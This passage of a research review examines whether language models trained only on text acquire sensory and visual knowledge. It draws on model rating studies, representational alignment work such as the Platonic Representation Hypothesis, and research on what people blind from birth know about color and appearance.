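The comparison can't isolate the effect of training on images, because GPT-4 and Gemini are later models that may also differ from GPT-3.5 and PaLM in size, training text and fine-tuning, and their makers have published few details. Xu and colleagues acknowledge this and call the analysis a pilot. Better text training alone might also produce the largest improvements on properties related to vision, since people write a lot about how things look.

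Some of the study's own results are evidence against images as the reason for GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3.5. In the comparison with individual raters, the largest improvement was on taste, where the shortfall fell from 2.79 standard deviations to 0.05. Human ratings of taste and vision are practically uncorrelated, so the team's account predicts little improvement on taste. Xu and colleagues also report that DeepSeek-V3 performed about as well as GPT-4. DeepSeek was still working on multimodal capabilities when it released V4, so V3 was almost certainly text-only.

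In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) asked 21 models to rate how closely 751 nouns relate to 14 aspects of experience, including color, sound, movement, emotion and time. They compared two text-only versions of Qwen3 with vision-trained versions of the same size. The text-only versions had higher average correlations with human ratings, at 0.703 versus 0.517 for the models with 8 billion parameters and 0.507 versus 0.457 for those with 4 billion. The versions may also differ in other parts of their training, so this doesn't show that training on images does harm. But they are better matched than GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, and the comparison gives no sign that training on images helps.

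### Missing knowledge or poor elicitation

Ratings depend on how well a model interprets the question and the scale, so a low score doesn't prove that the model lacks the knowledge. In *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, a commentary on the study by Xu and colleagues, Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025) ask how deeply sensory experience is embedded in language. One way to investigate this is to predict the human ratings from word statistics, without prompting a model.

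Chen, Parti and colleagues (2026), in *Chinese sensorimotor and embodiment norms for 3,000 lexicalized concepts*, predicted ratings by native Mandarin speakers from static word vectors computed from Chinese web pages and news. They fitted a linear regression for each of the six senses and five kinds of action. For 2,859 words, each held out in turn from the fitting, the predictions had an average correlation of 0.62 with the human ratings. For example, the predicted taste rating for "breakfast" was 3.0 on a scale from 0 to 5, and the human rating was 4.5.

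The correlations ranged from 0.39 for taste to 0.78 for vision. Taste and smell are hard to predict partly because more than 80% of the words have ratings below 1, so the ratings vary little. Every kind of action had a higher correlation than taste. But the correlations between PaLM's action ratings and those of individual people clustered around zero. The languages and measures differ, and the regression was trained on human ratings. Even so, PaLM is unlikely to have learned less about actions than simple static vectors contain, so its poor ratings probably understate its knowledge.

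Fine-tuning gives similar evidence. In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o-mini, a small vision-trained model, on human ratings of 2,358 English words and tested it on 1,572 others. Its RSA score against the human ratings rose from 0.19 to 0.72. When it was trained on Dutch ratings instead, its score on English words rose to 0.58. The Dutch data covered only the senses, but the model's ratings of actions improved too.

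The human ratings used for fine-tuning could not simply have given the model the answers, because the test used other words. As with a probe, the model must already have represented the words in a way that let it extend the ratings from one to another. Before fine-tuning, its ratings for vision correlated at −0.08 with people's. Since the model had been trained on images, it had probably misapplied the question or the scale rather than lacked visual knowledge. Wu and colleagues instead interpret the low initial scores as weak sensorimotor grounding, and the improvement as a reorganization of the model's representations. But when they trained the model on multiple-choice questions about perception, its ratings improved only slightly. This suggests that much of what it learned from the human ratings was how to do the rating task.

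More recent text-only models give good sensory ratings without special training. In the study by Chlapanis and colleagues, the average correlation with human ratings across five sensory properties was 0.81 for Qwen3 with 8 billion parameters and 0.73 for Llama 3.1 with 70 billion, compared with 0.89 for the best vision-trained model, Gemini 3 Flash. Smaller text-only versions did much worse, with 0.32 for Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters and −0.16 for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. The poor sensory ratings from GPT-3.5 and PaLM therefore can't be due to a general limit of learning from text.

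Models still have difficulty with movement. The same study included one movement property, whether a noun relates to one's own motion. For text-only models, correlations with human ratings ranged from 0.38 to 0.54 and did not consistently rise with model size. Training on images didn't solve the problem, since the correlation for Gemini 3.1 Pro was only 0.12. Xu and colleagues suggest that people rarely describe their movements in writing, or that knowledge of movement depends more on having a body.

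Noise in the human ratings may explain part of the difficulty. Trott and Bergen (2026), in *Contextualized sensorimotor norms*, collected ratings for 112 ambiguous words in four sentences each, so raters knew whether "table" meant furniture or rows of data. The average correlation between one person's ratings and those of the others was 0.64 for the senses and 0.47 for actions. GPT-4's ratings also matched people's better for the senses than for actions. Its correlations with human ratings ranged from 0.45 to 0.75 across all 11 properties. But noise can't explain the failures on actions that Xu and colleagues found, because they compared the models against how well people agreed with each other.

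A model may also give good ratings when asked directly but make little use of the same knowledge in other tasks. Chlapanis and colleagues asked the 21 models for four properties or associations of each of 293 abstract nouns. They sorted the responses into four categories: sensory and motor experience, emotions and other internal states, social life, and purely verbal association. Then they measured whether models and people used each category for the same nouns. The best model's correlation with people averaged only 0.38, compared with an estimated 0.97 between two groups of people. On the direct ratings, the best model reached 0.76, compared with an estimated 0.87 between groups of people. On the 93 nouns that appeared in both tasks, models reached 78% of the human benchmark when rating but only 32% when producing words freely.

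The models produced more verbal associations than people did, and fewer emotions and internal states. The difference is in which associations the models produce first rather than in what they have learned. It was smaller for concrete nouns than for abstract ones. In a second experiment, the models' correlations ranged from 0.36 to 0.53 for concrete nouns and from 0.18 to 0.37 for abstract ones.

Chlapanis and colleagues looked for the missing knowledge inside two vision-trained Gemma 3 models, using sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many separate features. For most properties, the best feature had a correlation of 0.6 to 0.8 with human ratings, and for some it matched human ratings better than the model's own ratings did. Choosing the best of many features inflates these correlations, and they call the results exploratory. But the results are further evidence that a model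 can represent more than its answers show.

Fine-tuning for conversation may contribute to the gap in free word production. With the same prompt, Qwen3's correlation with people was 0.45 without this fine-tuning and 0.36 with it. A lack of training images is an unlikely cause, since four of the five highest-scoring models in the main experiment were text-only.

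## Whether language models and vision models learn similar representations

DINOv2, a vision model from Meta, learned from photographs without captions or labels. Comparing it with a text-only language model is a stricter test than comparing a language model with human raters, because the raters share a language with the people who wrote the training text. If the two models represent the same things as similar, the most likely reason is that the photographs show the same world that the text describes.

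### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh et al., 2024) proposes that neural networks trained on different kinds of data are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of things. On this view, images and sentences are two kinds of shadow, and better models recover more of the reality behind them. The hypothesis concerns relations between things, so it doesn't imply that a language model could process a photograph.

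The team tested it on 1,024 images from Wikipedia and their captions. Vision models processed the images and text-only language models from the BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA families processed the captions. For each item $i$, the researchers listed the $k$ images with the most similar activations, $N_k^{\text{img}}(i)$, and the $k$ captions with the most similar activations, $N_k^{\text{txt}}(i)$. The mutual nearest-neighbor score is the average share of items that the two lists have in common:

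$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_k^{\text{img}}(i)\cap N_k^{\text{txt}}(i)|}{k}.$$

Here is an invented example with five captioned photographs and two neighbors each:

| Item | Neighbors by image | Neighbors by caption | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beagle on a sofa | cat, empty sofa | cat, wolf | 1 of 2 |
| Cat on a sofa | beagle, empty sofa | beagle, wolf | 1 of 2 |
| Empty sofa | beagle, cat | beagle, cat | 2 of 2 |
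| Wolf in snow | skier, beagle | beagle, cat | 1 of 2 |
| Skier in snow | wolf, empty sofa | wolf, beagle | 1 of 2 |

The score is (0.5 + 0.5 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.5)/5, or 0.6. Random lists would score $k/(n-1)$, which is 0.5 here, so 0.6 is hardly better than chance. The skier's second neighbor is also nearly arbitrary, because nothing else in the set resembles a skier.

With 1,024 items and ten neighbors each, random lists would score about 0.01. Huh and colleagues found that scores rose steadily as language models got better at predicting text, up to 0.16. A score of 0.16 means that the two models share, on average, between one and two of an item's ten neighbors. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the gap between 0.16 and a perfect score of 1 is noise or a real difference between the models.

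Huh and colleagues explain convergence using the link between learned vectors and pointwise mutual information (PMI). In their idealized world, every event produces exactly one image and one sentence, and no two events produce the same ones. The images of any two events therefore occur together exactly as often as their sentences do, so the PMI values are the same for both. Under mild conditions, a learner trained to tell pairs that occurred close together from random pairs reproduces these values in its vectors, as word2vec does, so an image learner and a text learner would independently arrive at the same similarities. To illustrate this, Huh and colleagues computed how often colors occur together in small photographs. The resulting layout of colors roughly matched those from CIELAB and from text-only language models.

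Real images and sentences don't correspond one to one. For example, a sentence can't convey everything about a solar eclipse, and a belief in free speech can't be photographed. Huh and colleagues therefore expect the information shared by the two media to limit how closely language and vision models agree. In a preliminary test, agreement scores were higher when captions were more detailed.

### Baselines and ceilings

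*Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) puts a score of 0.16 in context by applying the same measure to vision models trained to match images with text, and to pairs of models of the same kind. The table gives results for the Wikipedia captions and for DOCCI, a set of photographs with long, careful descriptions written by people.

| Models compared | Wikipedia | DOCCI |
|---|---|---|
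| Random lists | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Image-only model and text-only model | 0.14 | above 0.3 |
| Image and text sides of SigLIP 2 | 0.08 | 0.26 |
| Image and text sides of CLIP | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Image and text sides of Qwen3-VL-Embedding | 0.22 | 0.45 |
| Two models of the same kind | about 0.5 | about 0.5 |

The Wikipedia figure for separate models is the best match between DINOv3 (the successor to DINOv2) and Qwen3-8B. The DOCCI figure comes from DINOv2 or DINOv3 paired with language models that specialize in representing whole texts.

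Even two vision models score only about 0.5, so 1 is not a realistic ceiling. SigLIP 2 is designed to match images with text, but it still scores below 0.1 when the captions are poor. The separately trained models therefore have much more in common than a score of 0.16 suggests, but still much less than two models trained on the same kind of data.

### Network size and the number of items

Some of the apparent convergence came from the measures. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that wider and deeper networks get higher similarity scores even if their representations are unrelated. Width matters because, with many activations per item and few items, random activations produce chance correlations, which raise scores on measures such as centered kernel alignment. Depth matters because researchers usually compare every layer of one network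 with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs of layers and two 40-layer networks have 1,600, so deeper networks are more likely to get a high score by chance.

The team corrected for both by shuffling the captions among the images many times and repeating the whole analysis, including the choice of the best layers. If $\tau$ is the score that only 5% of the shuffled versions exceed, a raw score $s$ becomes $(s-\tau)/(1-\tau)$, or zero if $s$ is below $\tau$. After this correction, the correlation between centered kernel alignment and a language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for mutual nearest neighbors stayed near 0.85. Better language models therefore share more neighbors with vision models, but there is little evidence that the overall geometry converges. Gröger and colleagues also found that the models agreed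 on which items were close neighbors but not on how far apart they were.

The scores for color descriptions in the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen models came from small samples and each model's best layer, so the same two effects may have raised them.

The nearest-neighbor score has a different weakness. It uses each item's ten nearest neighbors, which are about 1% of a set of 1,024. In a set that small, the nearest neighbors of a photograph of a car may just be other vehicles. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) kept the same 1,024 items but looked for their neighbors among up to 15 million captioned images. In the larger set, the photograph's nearest neighbors in a vision model can be cars in the same pose, while its caption's nearest neighbors in a language model name the same make of car. The score for DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA, a text-only model, fell from 0.135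 to 0.008. That is still far above chance, but pairs of models of the same kind stayed between 0.35 and 0.62 as the set grew. When the team kept the neighborhoods at 1% of the growing set, the score for images and text was stable, so the agreement concerns broad categories of things.

Part of the drop could come from the captions, since a language model can't represent a pose that the caption leaves out. Koepke and colleagues therefore had Gemini, a vision-trained model, write captions of up to 500 words for photographs from ImageNet, a large set of pictures sorted into categories. Agreement rose with caption length but leveled off by 100 to 250 words. By then, agreement between images and text was 83% to 92% of the agreement between two vision models, as measured by centered kernel alignment, which mostly reflects the broadest differences between items. It was only 51% to 58% when measured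 by RSA, which depends on the order of all the similarities.

Koepke and colleagues conclude that vision and language models share a coarse layout but organize the details differently. However, when they applied RSA only to photographs within the same category, agreement between vision and language models reached 77% to 85% of the level between two vision models. Text therefore seems to preserve a good deal of the detail that vision models agree on. Captions written by a model, however long, may also omit differences that are hard to put into words.

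*Representations in vision and language converge in a shared, multidimensional space* (Simkova, Doerig and colleagues, 2026) compares vision and language in people. Its 63 participants arranged 100 photographs on a screen by similarity and separately did the same with one-sentence captions. The average photograph arrangement and the average caption arrangement had a correlation of 0.78. Short captions can therefore preserve most of the similarities between scenes, at least for readers who have seen such scenes. But individuals varied widely, and the average correlation between one person's photograph arrangement and another's caption arrangement was only 0.16.

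### Newer models and better captions

If convergence continues, language models better than those of 2024 should match vision models more closely. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models on the original Wikipedia captions and found that the match leveled off. When they measured ability by tests of reasoning and knowledge, a line fitted to the older models predicted the newer models' match scores less accurately than guessing the newer models' average. The trend partly continued when they measured ability by text prediction or everyday common sense.

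*Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* attributes the weaker trend to poor captions. Across 21 language models, the correlation between a model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and its match with DINOv3 was 0.46 on the Wikipedia captions and 0.66 on the DOCCI descriptions. It was still 0.59 after a language model cut the DOCCI descriptions to a tenth of their length, so length alone doesn't explain the difference. With only 21 models, the gap between 0.46 and 0.66 could be chance, but the trend on DOCCI is clear. Scores on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems, did not predict a model's match with vision models.

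The training method may matter more than model size. In *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, Balestriero and LeCun (2026) trained a text encoder to give similar vectors to two descriptions of the same image. Next-word prediction instead relates the beginning of a document to its continuation, and the two share the author's style and word choice as well as the subject. A model trained this way has to use part of its representation for style and word choice, which correspond to nothing in a photograph. Balestriero and LeCun proved that, in an idealized world, encoders trained on pairs of observations of the same scenes will learn the same representation in every medium, up to a rotation.

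Their encoder has 109 million parameters and scored 0.184 against DINOv2 on the Wikipedia captions. Qwen2.5-72B, a text-only model more than 600 times larger, scored 0.154. The encoder never processed an image, but training it required knowing which descriptions belonged to the same image, and ordinary text doesn't contain that information. The result shows how much visual structure descriptions can convey under favorable conditions, and suggests that next-word prediction is an inefficient way to extract it.

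### Changing what a vision model reports

Representations can be similar without functioning in similar ways. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects that the measured agreement may partly reflect spurious correlations, and suggests that a stronger version of the hypothesis would be based on an analysis of how representations function in tasks. Murphy and Brostow (2026) ran an experiment of this kind in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, transferring words from text-only models into a model that was processing a photograph.

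Researchers calculated, for each word, the direction of change in a model's activations that most increases its tendency to produce that word. They did this for text-only models such as Llama-3.1-8B, and for the activations that represent image patches in Qwen3-VL, a vision-trained model. They then used 1,446 words to fit a rotation from a text-only model's directions to Qwen3-VL's. A rotation can turn the whole set of directions but can't stretch it or move words separately. To test the rotation on words not used in the fitting, they subtracted Llama's direction for "dog" from its direction for "elephant", rotated the result, and added it to Qwen3-VL's activations for the patches of a dog photograph. After this change, Qwen3-VL reported an elephant.

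Such swaps succeeded in 91% of tests with directions from text-only models and in 99% with Qwen3-VL's own directions. When the photograph showed two dogs side by side and Murphy and Brostow made the swap in only one half, Qwen3-VL reported the new object in that half alone in 92% of tests. A rotation fitted to shuffled words never worked. Besides changing the name Qwen3-VL gave the object, the swaps shifted 74% of its answers to questions about visual attributes to fit the new object.

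Static word vectors account for a good part of this result. Rotated GloVe vectors succeeded in 51% of tests, compared with 74% for the language models' directions when Murphy and Brostow limited them to the same number of dimensions. Qwen3-VL had also learned from images paired with text, and its makers had trained its representations of image patches to be usable by a language model. The experiment may therefore show mainly that one language model's word directions resemble another's.

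Murphy and Brostow addressed this with 19 image classifiers that had learned to sort photographs into 1,000 categories without processing any text. Rotated directions from 23 language models, most of them text-only, still raised the classifiers' scores for the intended category, but by only 23% as much as the classifiers' own directions. About two-thirds of the increase also went to closely related categories. The intended category rose more than any of its close relatives in 47% of tests, compared with 29% by chance. Because people had chosen the categories, these classifiers had learned distinctions that already have names. The method revealed no such correspondence in DINOv2, which learned without categories, even though DINOv2's activations resemble those of language models.

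### Giving a text-only model images

An adapter is a small network that connects a vision model to a language model. The vision model converts an image into a list of vectors, and the adapter converts each of these into the kind of vector the language model receives for a token. The language model then processes the image together with the words of a question. In 2022 work cited by Huh and colleagues, Merullo and colleagues found that a single linear map was enough for good results on captioning and questions about images. LLaVA, a system from 2023, used an adapter with two layers.

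In *Learning to See Before Seeing*, Han, Tong and colleagues (2025) asked which kinds of text prepare a language model for visual training. They trained more than a hundred language models from scratch on different mixtures of text, then gave them all the same visual training. In the visual training, they first fitted an adapter on a million captioned images, leaving the language model and the vision model unchanged. They then trained the language model further on 3.5 million questions and instructions, about 2 million of them with images. They tested the models on 16 benchmarks in four groups: general questions about pictures, questions that need scientific or mathematical knowledge, reading text and charts, and "vision-centric" tasks such as counting objects and judging depth.

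In one experiment, Han and colleagues trained 16 models with 3 billion parameters, each on a single source. Models trained on code, mathematics, academic writing, or texts about art or food were among the best at vision-centric tasks. Training on general web pages worked best for general questions, for reading text, and for a separate test of whether an object is present in a picture, particularly if the object was small. Han and colleagues suggest that the variety of web text makes a model represent many details that narrower sources leave out.

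They then varied the share of particular kinds of text from 0% to 100%. Text that involves reasoning, such as code and mathematical arguments, improved overall visual scores up to a share of about 75%. Text that describes the visible world helped in small amounts, but more of it added little. The best mixture had about 60% reasoning text and 15% visual description. However, average scores across all the mixtures in the search ranged only from 30.7% to 32.7%, and they trained only one model on each mixture.

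Han and colleagues distinguish between reasoning, which comes from the text, and perception, which depends more on the visual training. More reasoning text improved performance on reasoning-heavy tasks by similar amounts with three vision models, while results on perceptual tasks varied by vision model. Removing perceptual questions from the visual training lowered performance most on general questions and reading. But the correlations supporting this distinction are weak, at 0.37 and 0.33.

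A larger experiment fits the division poorly. The team trained two 7-billion-parameter models on a trillion tokens each, one with the mixture that had worked best for language and the other with more code, mathematics and encyclopedia articles and much less literature. The table also shows the results when the team first trained the models on the visual questions without the images.

| Pretraining text | General | Knowledge | Reading text and charts | Vision-centric |
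|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best mixture for language | 46.9% | 28.4% | 21.5% | 46.3% |
| More reasoning text | 49.6% | 29.0% | 23.6% | 46.6% |
| More reasoning text, with training on questions without images | 50.9% | 31.3% | 22.6% | 47.3% |

The additional reasoning text mostly improved scores in the perceptual groups (general questions and reading) and hardly changed those on the vision-centric tasks. Training on questions without images raised the knowledge score by more than two points, about three times the gain from the new text mixture. A model can evidently guess the answers to some of the knowledge questions from their wording, so a higher score doesn't always mean that the model makes better use of the image.

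The models' explanations are also modest evidence of visual reasoning. A language model judged 4.5% of them logically sound when none of the text was about code, and 9.5% when all of it was. The explanations also became more than six times longer, which may partly be a habit learned from code.

### Visual structure or general structure

There are two ways to explain why text prepares a model for images. The text-only model may already represent how visible things relate to one another, so the adapter only has to connect the two representations. Or it may have learned general skills, such as following several steps or keeping track of parts and wholes, that it can apply to images after visual training.

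The best evidence that language models already contain visual structure comes from experiments that match images with text without using any pairs. As in the matching of 93 unlabeled colors, a program aligns the two sets using only the relations within each. It then assigns photographs to 100 ImageNet categories. Balestriero and LeCun report that the right category was among the top five guesses 64% of the time with their text encoder, and at most 56% of the time in earlier results with language models of up to 8 billion parameters. Random guessing would score 5%. No visual training connected the two sides, so the relations that made the match possible must already have been present in both. However, these relations are between broad categories, where Koepke and colleagues also found the most agreement.

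Adapters that leave the language model unchanged provide somewhat weaker evidence of the same kind. Balestriero and LeCun used a single linear map to connect image encoders to a language model that they had fine-tuned only on text, and the combined system could caption photographs. The map was the only part they fitted on pairs of images and captions. A linear map can't give a language model information about how dogs relate to wolves, but this one had up to 1.9 million parameters, so fitting it to the pairs could still have produced much of the match between the image and text representations.

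The results on code suggest that general structure in text helps models with vision more than descriptions of visible things do. Han and colleagues classified only 3.7% of the passages in their code data as describing anything visible, compared with 27% in web pages. Yet models trained only on code were among the best at vision-centric tasks. These models probably learned little from code about how objects look, but programs do contain counting, nesting and step-by-step procedures. Code can also contain coordinates and instructions for drawing shapes, so it has some spatial content.

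These explanations are compatible because they concern different abilities. Matching categories without pairs requires knowing which things are alike, and counting the objects in a picture takes a procedure that works on any objects. The experiments by Han and colleagues can't show how much each contributes, because the second stage of visual training changed the language model. A cleaner test would keep the language model fixed, fit the adapter on photographs of some categories, and check whether the model could recognize and describe the others.

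## What people blind from birth know about color and appearance

People blind from birth have to learn about color from what others say and what they can infer from it, so their knowledge shows how much a person can learn about the visible world without seeing it. The philosopher John Locke expected this to be very little. He thought a blind person could learn to call marigolds yellow but might take the word to describe their texture.

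Color is a better test than most visual properties, because blind people can learn about many of the others without sight, for example by feeling an object's size and shape. Ostarek and Bottini (2021), in *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment*, point out that even "glimmer" and "stare" have links to other senses, since things that glimmer are usually smooth and staring takes muscular effort. Color is accessible only to sight. Yet many blind people know that red is closer to orange than to green and that colors form a circle, according to *Current Perspectives on Abstract Concepts and Future Research Directions*, a 2023 consensus paper.

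### The appearance of animals

Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, compared 20 adults blind from birth with 20 sighted adults of similar age and education. Participants read animal names on cards, in Braille or in print. They ordered 13 animals by size and 15 by height. They also sorted 30 animals into piles three times, once each by shape, skin texture and color. For each of the 435 pairs of animals, the researchers calculated the share of people in each group who had put both in the same pile, and correlated the two groups' shares.

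| Property | Correlation between the groups | One blind person with the sighted group (average) | One sighted person with the other sighted people (average) | Ease of naming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.81 | 0.46 | 0.60 | 0.11 |
| Skin texture | 0.77 | 0.44 | 0.74 | 0.17 |
| Color | 0.35 | 0.12 | 0.53 | 0.47 |

The last column gives the chance that two words picked at random from sighted participants' descriptions of an animal's pile are the same. Blind participants agreed with sighted participants least about color, and every blind participant's color piles were distinguishable from those of the sighted group. If blind people learned about appearance mainly from descriptions such as "elephants are gray", they should have agreed with the sighted most about color, because it was by far the easiest property to name.

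Blind and sighted participants' average rankings of the animals by size and height were nearly identical, but individual blind participants were less accurate. They gave 50% of the animals the same size rank as a separate sighted group did, while the sighted participants matched that group on 81%. Both groups ranked elephants and rhinos above bears and cows, but only the sighted participants consistently ranked bears above cows.

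Kim and colleagues conclude that blind people mostly infer an animal's appearance from the kind of animal it is. Someone who has learned that ostriches are birds, and that birds have wings and feathers, can infer that ostriches have them too. This works poorly for color, because animals as different as polar bears, swans and sheep can all be white.

The blind participants' errors fit this explanation. Half thought hippos have fur, as most land mammals do. When asked which of a parrot, an ostrich and a giraffe has the most different shape, 65% of sighted participants chose the parrot, while 63% of blind participants chose the giraffe, the only one that isn't a bird. The way blind participants sorted animals by color also correlated slightly with how closely the animals are related (0.21), whereas the way sighted participants sorted them did not (0.03).

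### The dispute over word statistics

Lewis, Zettersten and Lupyan (2019), in *Distributional semantics as a source of visual knowledge*, replied that much of this knowledge is available from word statistics, without explicit inference. They found that similarities between the animals' static word vectors partly predicted how people had sorted the animals. The vectors contained much less information about color than about shape. They also reflected how closely the animals are related, so even people who infer appearance from kind could have learned the kinds from word statistics.

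In their reply, *Inference is key to learning appearance from language*, Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019) agreed that language is probably a key source of this knowledge but argued that people use it to make inferences. On every property, blind and sighted people agreed with each other more than with the vectors. The vectors matched people's judgments of shape but not of texture, and implied that goldfish have feathers, an error no participant made.

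A second reply challenged the assumption that people often mention what is easy to name. Ostarek, van Paridon and Montero-Melis (2019), in *Sighted people’s language is not helpful for blind individuals’ acquisition*, counted color words in 750 million words of film and television subtitles. For 23 of the 30 animals, the color that speakers mentioned most often was not the typical one. They said "white elephant" more often than "gray elephant", for example. Only 25% of the color descriptions gave the animal's typical color. This is reporting bias, the tendency to leave out the obvious and mention the unusual.

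Given the subtitle counts, blind people may know little about animal colors because they rarely hear the correct ones. This removes the main argument against learning from descriptions. But the counts don't explain why blind people's errors depend on the kind of animal. Those errors also don't prove that people reason explicitly from an animal's kind to its appearance. "Hippo" occurs in similar contexts to the names of furry mammals, so a learner that relied only on such similarities might also conclude that hippos have fur.

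New words would be a better test. Kim and colleagues note that a person who hears that "florbs" are a type of bird can immediately infer that they have feathers. A table of static word vectors has no entry for "florb", but a language model can process the sentence that introduces it. The failures of static vectors in this dispute are therefore weak evidence about what larger text-only models can infer.

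Blind people may also be more sensitive to word statistics than sighted people. Anceresi, Gatti and colleagues (2024, *Visual experience modulates the sensitivity to the distributional history of words*) reanalyzed an experiment in which 21 early-blind and 21 sighted Italians decided whether sounds were real words. Both groups responded faster to words whose vectors had very similar neighbors, and the effect was stronger in the blind group. The difference between the groups was barely statistically significant (p = 0.047).

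### What blind people associate with colors

Text contains more information about what people associate with colors than about the colors of animals. In a study by Armin Saysani and colleagues, 12 people blind from birth and 20 sighted people rated nine color words on 17 scales, such as cold to hot and unripe to ripe. Van Paridon and Lupyan, in *Implicit communication of word meaning through co-occurrence*, reanalyzed these ratings and collected more from 130 sighted people. Blind and sighted people gave very similar ratings, although blind people differed more among themselves. Static word vectors computed from fiction predicted both groups' ratings about equally well.

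To find out where the vectors' associations came from, van Paridon and Lupyan deleted parts of the text and recomputed the vectors. Deleting every sentence that contained both a color word and a word from one of the scales, such as "red" and "hot", made no meaningful difference. They then asked 100 sighted people for words that connect a color with an adjective, such as "ice" for blue and cold. Deleting every sentence that contained any of the 242 most common answers weakened the predictions substantially. This removed 31% of the text, but a different deletion that removed 80% weakened the predictions less, so the loss of text alone can't explain the result.

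These associations therefore persist without direct co-occurrences, as the order of the months does, because other words convey the same information. But the experiment tested which adjectives go with a color, not which colors are alike.

Blind people's associations with color can be weaker than sighted people's. In *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?*, Barilari, de Heering and colleagues (2018) asked 46 early-blind and 46 sighted people that question. Judging by the published test statistics, 42 of the sighted participants and 31 of the blind ones chose red as the heavier color. Both results are above chance, but the groups differ significantly. Barilari and colleagues conclude that people can learn the association from language and that seeing colors may strengthen it.

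### Why things have the colors they do

Blind people seem to learn the reasons for colors more reliably than the colors themselves. *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories* (Hauptman, Keil and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier work by Judy Kim and colleagues, including *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults* (2021). Only half of the blind participants called bananas yellow, compared with all of the sighted participants. But both groups thought that two stop signs are more likely to be the same color than two cars. A stop sign's color helps drivers recognize it, while a car's color doesn't affect how it drives. Someone who understands this can answer correctly without knowing that stop signs are red.

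Hauptman and colleagues asked 19 adults blind from birth and 59 sighted adults to estimate how many colors each of 60 objects has. The objects came in pairs of similar shape, such as a fairy tale book and an instruction manual. Blind individuals' estimates had an average correlation of 0.59 with those of a sighted reference group, compared with 0.72 for other sighted individuals. In both groups, the estimates correlated strongly with separate ratings of how much having many colors helps an object's function (0.82 for the blind group and 0.84 for the sighted). One blind participant explained that fairy tale books are for children and that "colors grab a kid's attention".

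This is good evidence that blind people understand what colors are for, but weaker evidence that they worked out their estimates from that understanding, because the objects were familiar and they may have heard the colors described. Using invented objects would be a stricter test.

The team also tested a version of GPT-4 that they call text-only. Its estimates had an average correlation of 0.5 with those of individuals in both groups, but GPT-4 was trained on images as well as text, so this result doesn't show what a model can learn from text alone.

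Reporting bias seems to mislead some language models more than it misleads blind people. Citing *Learning about color from language* (Liu, van Paridon and Lupyan, 2025), Hauptman and colleagues report that smaller models sometimes name an unusual color that writers often mention, such as green for bananas. They add that modern models readily name the colors sighted people would. Their example is GPT-4, which gives "brown" for aardvarks and "pink" for axolotls, but it may have learned these colors from images.

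### Gestures, features and sensory ratings

Most of these studies used words for both the questions and the answers, so they may have missed differences that are hard to put into words. In *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences*, Mamus, Speed and colleagues (2025) therefore asked 30 sighted Turkish speakers and 30 who had been blind from birth or early childhood to convey words by silent gestures, with six seconds for each word. Blind participants were as likely as sighted ones to gesture for things they could handle, such as a spoon, but less likely to gesture for animals and for large objects such as a bridge. They were also less likely to trace an outline in the air or act out an animal with their own body.

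Part of this difference could be due to practice, since blind people can't watch others gesture. But a general lack of practice would probably have affected the gestures for spoons too. When the same participants listed the features of each thing in words, the two groups' lists were broadly similar but differed in the details, particularly for animals. This agrees with the sorting experiment, in which blind people knew the broad groups of animals better than the differences within them.

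Speed, Poort and colleagues (2025), in *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations*, asked 17 early-blind and 17 sighted Dutch speakers to rate how strongly people experience 100 things through each sense, on a scale from 0 to 5. The average ratings for vision did not differ significantly between the blind group (4.09) and the sighted group (4.36), though a study this small could miss a modest difference. The blind group gave higher ratings for touch (3.35 against 2.74).

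The team asked about people in general because they assumed blind participants would otherwise rate vision at 0 for everything. The vision ratings therefore show that blind people know how much others rely on sight, not that their own concepts contain anything visual. Xu and colleagues reworded their question to language models in much the same way, so the models' ratings should be read with the same caution. The blind participants' higher ratings for touch suggest that they also drew on their own experience.

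Blind people may also know an object's color without using it much. Kim and colleagues describe an earlier study in which blind people were less likely than sighted people to consider color when judging which objects were similar, even if they knew, for example, that bananas are yellow.

### Limits of the comparison with language models

Blind people touch, hear, smell and move, and they talk with others about things both can perceive. A text-only model does none of this. The studies therefore show that language and the other senses together can replace much of what sight provides. They do not show that language alone can replace all the senses.

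Touch may explain why blind people know more about the shape and texture of animals than about their color. Locke argued that a blind person could learn the shape of a statue from a description, having felt other shapes, but not its color. Similarly, blind people have felt furry things, but they may know "white" only through its connections to other words. Kim and colleagues doubt this explanation, because blind people do learn a good deal about color, but they concede they can't fully rule it out. If touch is the explanation, the results for color are the best guide to what a learner without any senses could achieve.

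Sight also seems to help young children learn visual words, even if it isn't necessary. Campbell, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Early Production of Imperceptible Words by Infants and Toddlers*, matched each of 36 blind children with two sighted children who had equally large vocabularies. The blind children said fewer highly visual words, such as "blue" and "see". Speed and colleagues cite evidence that blind and sighted children hear largely similar language, including visual words, so lack of exposure probably doesn't explain the difference.

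People born blind also have brains that evolved in sighted animals. *Neural specialization for ‘visual’ concepts emerges in the absence of vision* reports that blind adults' brains have distinct patterns of activity for living things, even though their similarity judgments about birds differ from those of sighted people. Some of this organization may be innate, whereas a language model usually starts training with random weights.

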